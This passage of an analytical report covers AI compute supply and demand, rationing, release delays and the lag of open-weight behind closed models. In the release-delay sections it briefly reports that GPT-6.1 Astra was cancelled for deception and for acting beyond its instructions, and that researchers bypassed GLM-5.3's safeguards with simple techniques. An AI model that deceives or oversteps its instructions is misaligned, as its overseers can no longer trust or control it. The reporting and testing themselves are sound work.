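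The rise was also uneven. Willison (2026) notes that the median researcher's spending stayed near $150 a day into July and then climbed to about $600, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase may partly reflect a higher price per token. Spending is also an input to research, not a result, and it rises even when agents waste tokens.

OpenAI also reports that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. The clearest sign of an eased bottleneck is the drop in attendance at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance has fallen so far that one team stopped holding them.

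### The Navier–Stokes result

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 shows how quickly many agents can work when they need no experiments. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

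The result is also evidence that thousands of agents can usefully share one problem. Trammell had identified difficulty in doing so as a possible limit on automated research. The 100 agent-years may not include all the work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

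Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a proof without a real-world experiment. The agents needed chips to run, but they did not have to train a new model to check whether an argument was valid. In AI research, 88 hours is only enough time for one three-day training run, no matter how many agents are available to design the next one.

AI agents could test many ideas in parallel if they had enough chips. If 10,000 agents each tested one idea on 64 H100s for three days, they would occupy 640,000 H100s, more than a third of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The agents would have to choose which ideas to test, or find smaller tests that they could trust.

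Some AI research resembles mathematics in that its results are easy to check. In a recurring Anthropic test, a new model tries to make training code run faster, and anyone can measure the speedup by running the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Large numbers of agents could probably make rapid progress on such problems. They are less likely to do so on training methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

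## Computing supply and the demand for running models

There is a simple argument that a shortage of chips for serving users can't delay deployment much. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that its developer should be able to run millions of copies on the same chips as soon as training ends. Figures on supply and demand are mostly relevant to public release and wide use, because a company's own staff are only a small part of a model's users.

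### Copies on the training chips

Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a convenient example. If it took 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the chips averaged about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. To process one token, a model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its active parameters (the ones it uses for that token). A model with an assumed 200 billion of them needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token:

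6.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 160 million tokens a second

At 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, this is enough for 4.6 million simultaneous streams of text. Newer training runs imply more streams. The New York Times put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. On the same assumptions, the chips used for that training could run about nine million streams.

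The calculation leaves out the input, such as the documents or code that come with a request. Each input token takes about as much arithmetic as an output token. Here is the same example with longer inputs:

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens a second | Streams at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| none | 160 million | 4.6 million |
| 8,000 | 18 million | 510,000 |
| 25,000 | 6.2 million | 180,000 |
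| 128,000 | 1.2 million | 36,000 |

An input of 25,000 tokens is typical when an AI agent is writing software. But agents reread much of the same text at every step, so a company can store the results of the first reading and reuse them. If it did this for 80% of the input in the third row, the number of streams would rise from 180,000 to about 770,000. But the stored results take up a lot of the chips' fastest memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how companies have to move some of these results to slower memory and back during long conversations.

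Long reasoning has a similar effect. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, it occupies its stream for over five minutes, compared with half a minute for the answer alone. The same chips therefore produce about a tenth as many answers.

Even the lowest number in the table is more than three times the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. The argument is therefore strong for a company's first use of its own model, if the company can spare the chips from its experiments, but weaker for wide use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI converts this to about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. Without stored inputs, the Grok 4 chips could supply about 530,000 people at that rate, enough for a few very large companies.

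The number of agents a cluster can run also depends heavily on the type of chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's figures of 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip for the GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. At that rate, 200,000 H200s would run only 280,000 agents. Nvidia has reason to choose a flattering test, and the results depend on the model and the task, but the H200's low figure shows how far real service can fall short of a calculation based on arithmetic alone.

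### Epoch AI's capacity model

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* extends the calculation to the whole world and includes the time chips spend moving data. It assumes that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips, runs Kimi K2.6. This open-weight model from Moonshot AI has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

Processing the input, called prefill, mostly keeps the chips busy with arithmetic. Writing the answer, called decoding, mostly keeps them waiting for memory. For each new token, a rack of 72 GB200s has to fetch about 500 gigabytes of weights, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 0.87 seconds over a 1,000-token answer. The rack can serve many users with each reading of the weights, so it becomes more efficient as more people share it. For 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time to serve B users is:

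time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

In the formula, 1.5 is the time for each user's arithmetic, 869 is the time to read the weights, and 0.5 is the time to read each user's stored text. The formula takes the larger of the arithmetic and memory totals because the rack can do arithmetic for some users while it fetches data for others. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the memory reads take 919, so the arithmetic units are idle 84% of the time. The two totals are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone down without increasing the rack's total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the totals are equal at only 130 users.

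Epoch AI also accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Chips rarely reach their rated speeds, so Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. These corrections lower the estimated output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still an extrapolation.

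The final estimate is that the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of this capacity, 3.4-fold a year, is the rate at which the chips' total arithmetic speed was growing. Their total memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

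Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including input. The estimate of tenfold yearly growth is based on this total and on Google's traffic. Epoch AI also estimated that programmers would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if everyone who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

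If both growth rates hold, the time until demand exceeds supply is:

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

| Input length | Supply (output tokens a second) | Time until demand passes it, from 200 million | Time until demand passes it, from 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 months | already passed |

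The middle row fits the demand figures best, because Epoch AI assumed 25,000-token inputs when it calculated them. The table assumes that supply and demand were measured on the same day. If the demand figures describe May 2026 and the supply figures describe the end of 2025, each crossing comes about ten months later, counting from the end of 2025. The 4 billion figure is probably too high, because it is based on the $300 a day that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend, not what they actually spend.

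Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because the mix of small and large models behind the traffic is unknown. Prices also changed over the period, which affects how much people use models. The comparison ignores efficiency improvements, which let smaller models replace larger ones but also make new uses worthwhile.

The projection also depends on the choice of Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 8 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and is priced 7.5 times as high per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin, while Moonshot charges little more than its costs. On those guesses, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run, so the same chips would produce roughly a quarter as many tokens. If everyone wanted a model of that size, demand would pass supply about 15 months sooner.

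### Supply growth in late 2026

The capacity to run agents has grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May, according to newer figures. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured this capacity with an index that rates chips on their memory and the connections between them as well as on arithmetic. Total arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. The difference comes from newer chips, which have improved most in the memory and connections that limit agents' speed.

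If computing capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, demand takes longer to exceed supply. In the middle row of the table, the shortest time rises from five months to six, and the longest from 3.2 years to 4.4. But Epoch AI expects capacity to grow more slowly in future, and companies can install better chips only as fast as factories produce them.

The computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, which fits the 2.6-fold figure. At that rate, about three fifths of all AI computing capacity is less than a year old.

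Some signs point to a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet reported sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. Meanwhile, the chips Broadcom shipped for Google in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter.

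Demand may have accelerated too. Peter Walker, head of data at OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, reported in August that agents there were using 7.3 trillion tokens a week, 14 times as many as six months earlier. Use by people grew only 2.8-fold, to 1.4 trillion. Combined use grew about 8.5-fold in half a year, far faster than Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year. However, one marketplace may not be typical, and much of what agents read is stored text that takes little extra computation.

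Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each AI chip, because its supply limits how many chips companies can make. If the agents worked without a break, they would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The estimate is 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

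These numbers assume that every chip runs agents, so they are upper limits. They also assume that there are data centres to house the chips, and Li and Bye warn that slow construction could delay the chips' use.

### Lead times for new capacity

If demand for a new model turns out higher than expected, the company's response depends on how much compute it needs. Epoch AI estimated the typical delays in 2025:

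| What the company does | Typical spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Builds a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Builds a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pays for a major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pays for a new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

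On average, the lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute, but it varies a lot among large data centres. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus site in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, was on course to take four to five years. Companies can open large sites in stages, so the first buildings may be running long before the last are finished.

The table shows the delay after an unexpected rise in demand, which not every new model faces. Companies order chips and buildings years ahead, so the capacity arriving this month results from decisions made in 2024 or 2025. A new model can use all of that capacity immediately. If the industry forecast demand correctly, users may never notice the lead times. If its forecast was too low, spending more in the first year can do little except move chips from one user to another.

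Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because investors would want to see returns on one round of building before paying for the next, and each round would take longer. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

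The slowdown has not clearly begun. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Growth in worldwide chip sales did fall sharply, but mostly before 2025. A slowdown caused by longer lead times would also appear late, because companies began the sites opening now when lead times were shorter.

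Early growth in AI computing also drew on spare capacity that no longer exists on the same scale. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games. Manufacturers could switch these factories to AI chips without building new ones. Once AI uses most of that capacity, further growth has to wait for new equipment and buildings.

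In 2025, the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into one unit, as Epoch AI found in March 2026. Li and Bye still treat memory as the limit for chips shipped through 2027. The plants that make the processors have not been the main limit so far, so a larger plant would not produce more AI chips until the suppliers of memory and packaging had also expanded.

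Power is the next obstacle, because a finished data centre can't open without a grid connection or its own generators. In 2026, some developers had to wait for connections. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. A company can reduce the delay by starting the paperwork before it has the money, but this doesn't make construction faster.

Money may be less of a constraint, at least for the largest companies. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Smaller suppliers have had more trouble. In November 2026, Anthropic listed about $895 billion of compute commitments. The analyst Nick Patience notes that up to $44.6 billion of this, with the cloud company Nscale, depended on financing that had not yet been secured. Anthropic could also cancel a $34.9 billion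 contract with Lambda, which had missed a lease deadline. A signed contract is therefore weak evidence that the chips will be running on schedule.

### Rationing in 2026

By May 2026, Anthropic was cutting its customers' quotas at busy times and offering them incentives to use Claude at quieter ones. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience reports, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey included limits set by customers' price plans as well as those caused by capacity shortages, so some of these companies could have solved the problem by paying more.

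Google's cap on Meta's use of Gemini is clearer evidence of a shortage, because Meta was willing to buy more than Google could supply. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams. *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) reports that the cap delayed some of Meta's projects. Constantin reports that Meta also moved some of the work to its own model, Muse Spark. Other Google customers faced limits too, but few have their own model to use instead.

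OpenAI closed Sora, its video generation app, that same year. Closing an app that uses a lot of compute frees chips for other products. The closure is weaker evidence of a shortage than a cap on a paying customer's usage, since a company may also close an app because it loses money or has too few users.

This rationing is surprising if Epoch AI's capacity model is roughly right. At 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, worldwide traffic of 5 billion tokens a second includes about 190 million output tokens. That is about a thirtieth of the 6 billion a second that the GB200s and GB300s could produce.

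These chips made up about 40% of the world's total capacity, so counting the rest would multiply supply by at most 2.5. But much of that total was used for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers. If other companies divide their chips in the same way, these two corrections roughly cancel out. If the models are as expensive to run as GPT-5.5, the thirtyfold surplus then falls to about sevenfold.

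The remaining surplus may be smaller than it appears, because companies need enough chips for their busiest hour and some chips that Nvidia has sold are not yet running. Traffic figures also count only the requests that companies served, so they exclude what customers would have used without the limits. The shortage in mid-2026 still seems, from these figures, to have been concentrated at particular companies and busy times. One company's spare chips do little for another's customers unless the first company is willing to rent them out.

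Companies also ration partly by choice. Anthropic could more than triple the compute that serves its customers by stopping all research and training. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's model, a tripling would keep supply ahead of demand for about one more year. No leading company is likely to do this voluntarily, but moving some compute from research and training to customers is the quickest way to meet a sudden rise in demand.

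By the end of November, the shortage showed signs of easing. Parekh reports that Anthropic was handing back some rented chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips by almost 30%. The November restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres may also free chips for others. These reports seem to conflict with the Futurum survey from the same month. Anthropic may have been replacing expensive chips with cheaper ones, in which case handing some back is little evidence of whether it has enough. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated on 18 November, still describes demand as greater than supply.

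### Cheaper tokens and smaller models

The posted prices of AI models have kept falling, but this does not rule out a chip shortage, because companies can limit their customers' use instead of raising prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the improving quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year.

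The price of a finished task, by contrast, stopped falling. Reasoning models used more tokens for each task, which cancelled out the savings on each token. This higher token use also means that better models can increase the load on chips even when the number of users stays the same. Zhu's adjustment for quality is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated price trend by two thirds.

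Other researchers find much faster falls. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, whose work Stewart summarises, estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year for three years. They measure the lowest cost of reaching a given score, whereas Zhu tracks prices across the market, including models that aren't the cheapest way to reach that score. The cheapest option is the better guide to whether a shortage will last, because customers who can't get or afford a large model can switch to it.

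Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly fall in running costs, which excludes cheaper hardware, gives a rough idea of how much smaller models add to supply. If the compute needed fell at the same rate, and hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, the supply of answers at that level would grow about tenfold a year:

3.4 × 3 ≈ 10

This is about the same as Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in demand, so demand might never overtake supply for people satisfied with what last year's models could do. People who want the newest model, or who give it longer and longer tasks, benefit little from this. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon become as good as today's frontier models.

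This would mean that very large numbers of people or agents could use a new ability only some time after its release. Li and Bye's figures imply that the same chips can run at least 30 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5. If the number of agents that could run at Fable 5's level grew tenfold a year, it would rise 30-fold in about 18 months. Until then, Fable 5's developer would have to ration access, most likely by price, and programmers would probably be among the first customers to get it.

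## Release dates and the time rivals take to catch up

The release lag is the time between the end of a model's training and its public release. It may last months, during which only the developer's staff and chosen testers can use the model. The matching lag is the time from that release until another developer has a model as good. Neither lag includes the time people take to adopt a model once they can get it.

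### How long finished models wait

Developers publish release dates but very rarely say when training ended. They have commercial reasons for secrecy, and the end of training is hard to define anyway, because post-training can continue almost until release. Epoch AI notes only that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. For a few models, there is an earlier date to count from:

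| Model | Earlier date | Public release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training ended in August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | training took place between January and April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | nearly 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was training Astra-class models on 7 August 2026 | September 2026 | about a month |

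The dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Amodei's remark in January 2025 that it was trained 9 to 12 months earlier. If he meant the updated version of October 2024, the lag was 6 to 9 months. GPT-4's seven months probably include post-training as well as safety tests. For o3, the gap is a minimum if OpenAI released the same version it had announced. OpenAI's records show reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models in August, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) dates the launch of GPT-6 Astra to September, so the model may have been finished less than a month before its launch.

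We can't tell from four cases with such different starting points whether the release lag is getting longer. But they show that a company can have a model months before its customers do, so the lag delays public use but not first use inside the laboratory.

### Delays in the EU and the UK

Some countries get new AI models later than others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's release in the United States with its release in Europe. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did this most often, with about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in the UK.

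GovAI then used public sources to judge the main cause in 68 cases. (This total probably counts a model twice if it was held back in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26.) It tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation, mostly data protection law and how it applies to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than text-only models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of compute, weak support for local languages or an unfinished product.

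Compute was therefore identified as the main cause in at most 13% of the cases, but this is weak evidence about whether chips limit deployment in general. A shortage that delayed a release everywhere would not appear in a comparison with the United States. A company short of chips can also release a model in every country and cap each customer's usage, as Anthropic and Google did in 2026.

The delays rarely affected the best model at the time. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late while it ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index. European developers could still build on the model from the start. GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, and no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of the earlier delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last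 ten months the data cover, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

### Models held back in 2026

By 2026, developers were withholding some models from the public worldwide. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to trusted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

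Within about five months, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with a similar ability to build attacks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Even if Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for years, defenders' head start would have ended when a rival released a comparable model.

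On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Mowshowitz records that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer than planned for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra.

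Anthropic has announced that it will not put new frontier models on general release until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This latest pause has no end date. Anthropic can still use such models itself, but it will wait 14 days before using each one for research on AI capabilities. It has also postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Unlike the pause on releases, the later start delays internal use by more than two weeks.

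More chips for serving customers would not have sped up any of these releases. OpenAI needed a model that behaved better, and Anthropic needed better safeguards. Development time therefore limited public release, although both companies were also short of compute.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers can measure the matching lag more reliably than the release lag, because they need only release dates and test scores. Most of them compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points on its capabilities index. In May 2026, it put the average for that year at four months, or 8 points.

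For the later estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted two models as level if the open-weight model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

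This test is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The 8-point gap also supports the longer estimate, because the record has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points take over six months.

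*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 93 days on 3 December 2026. That is how long it had been since a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An average over many days is therefore longer than the lag at launch.

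Raschka also gives the lag at launch for earlier models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026. These figures show no steady trend. In June 2026, *Prediction*, a blog post by Doubleword, which sells AI services, extended a recent trend to forecast that the gap would close on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. Across the 18 benchmarks the post covered, the average lag had stayed at just under five months, but in coding alone it had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

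Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open-weight models are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The two groups of benchmarks may also test different skills, so training for the tests may not explain the whole difference.

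The method used there also produces longer lags because it records how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model first did. Suppose closed models reach a score of 50 in January and 60 in July, and no open model reaches 50 until one scores 60 in October. The lag is nine months at 50 and three months at 60. The analysis counts both, whereas Raschka would count only the three months. This difference may explain why the analysis finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1, even though Raschka's figures show a longer lag for DeepSeek-R1 than for Kimi K3.

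Another approach uses the length of tasks that models can complete, or their time horizon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits METR's data and estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months in the same data, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). When the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, an open-weight model would have one of about seven hours.

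The lag is longer for models that people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag may be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. A single card lets one person use a model's abilities privately, which matters for misuse, but it can't run many agents at once, so it adds little to the world's capacity to deploy AI widely.

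### Lags in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most detailed measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack that has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

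AISI has less confidence in the result from the simulated networks, because it used only a few of them. The comparison also came too early to include an open-weight rival to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

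GLM-5.3 then reduced the gap but did not close it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the model level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a somewhat shorter lag of five months. Both could be right, because Anthropic looked mainly at the ability to build complete attacks, while Barry's figure combines many benchmarks. The model is good enough to be useful to an attacker. In a test included in Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

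| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | 3 months |

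All of these lags are measured from a closed model's release, or at best its announcement. If a developer holds a model for three months before release and an open-weight rival matches it four months after release, the measured lag is four months, although the ability has existed for seven. Holding models back for longer makes the gap look smaller, because the comparison then omits the most capable closed models.

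### What Chinese developers' results say about compute

Chinese companies provide a rough natural experiment, because they have far less compute than their American rivals. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, and that leading American laboratories have about 3.5 times as much as leading Chinese ones. Parrack guesses that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute might do research 1.9 times as fast.

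If two laboratories started level and worked in isolation at those speeds, the slower one would fall further and further behind:

lag = time elapsed × (1 − 1/1.9)

It would be 11 months behind after two years and 17 months behind after three. In fact, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Moonshot's recent models were only two or three months behind at launch. The American advantage may not have been so large throughout, but the comparison suggests that Chinese companies benefit from work done elsewhere.

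Matching a known ability takes less compute each year. If the amount needed falls sixfold a year, as in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute could match a rival after about eight months. At Scher's median of 16-fold, it could do so after about five. If compute matters, one would therefore expect a lag of several months while better methods make up for the missing chips.

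Some Chinese models have caught up faster than this. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 11 times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, against GPT-5's 150. If better methods explained the whole saving, the compute needed would be falling about 170-fold a year. But the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed, and there may be other explanations.

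Distillation is the most disputed of them. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation were essential, restricting access to a model should make it harder to match. Z.ai got close to Mythos Preview in five months although few people could use it, but that doesn't show distillation was unnecessary. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in the same month, and Z.ai could have learned from that model instead, since AISI says it made a similar jump in cyber ability.

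Known methods may be at least as important. Kimi K3 came from scaling up data, algorithms and other things the industry already understood, according to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. A follower that knows which ideas work can skip many of the experiments that seem to take most of a leading lab's research compute, even if it never copies a model's output.

Training for benchmarks probably makes the gap look shorter than it is. If the lag on private benchmarks is accurate, Chinese companies are closer to nine months behind than five, and their shortage of compute sets them back more than the usual figures suggest. If a Chinese laboratory rents many chips abroad, it has more compute than a count of the chips inside China would suggest, so its results are weaker evidence of how well a company can do with little compute.

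Compute alone may not be enough to keep up. Amazon, which has vast data centres, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Raschka puts it 175 days behind the closed frontier at launch, almost three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have spent little of its compute on Ergo, but the result fits the view that skill and good data can matter more than chips when a company is following others.

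The shortage of chips seems to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve more than it limits their release of competitive models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched closed models from about three months earlier, but the company then had to stop taking new subscriptions. Parrack argues that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

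### The November 2026 chip rule

A new American rule tests how much rented chips matter. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them.

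The forecast that Moonshot's major releases would come a year or more apart, instead of six months, assumes that the company loses this access entirely, but Moonshot may find other chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the forecast to unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how its losses appear.

Doubling the time between releases would less than double the average matching lag. Suppose every major Kimi model is two months behind at launch, as K3.1 Pro was. With a release every six months, the lag rises from two months to eight and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it rises from two to fourteen and averages eight.

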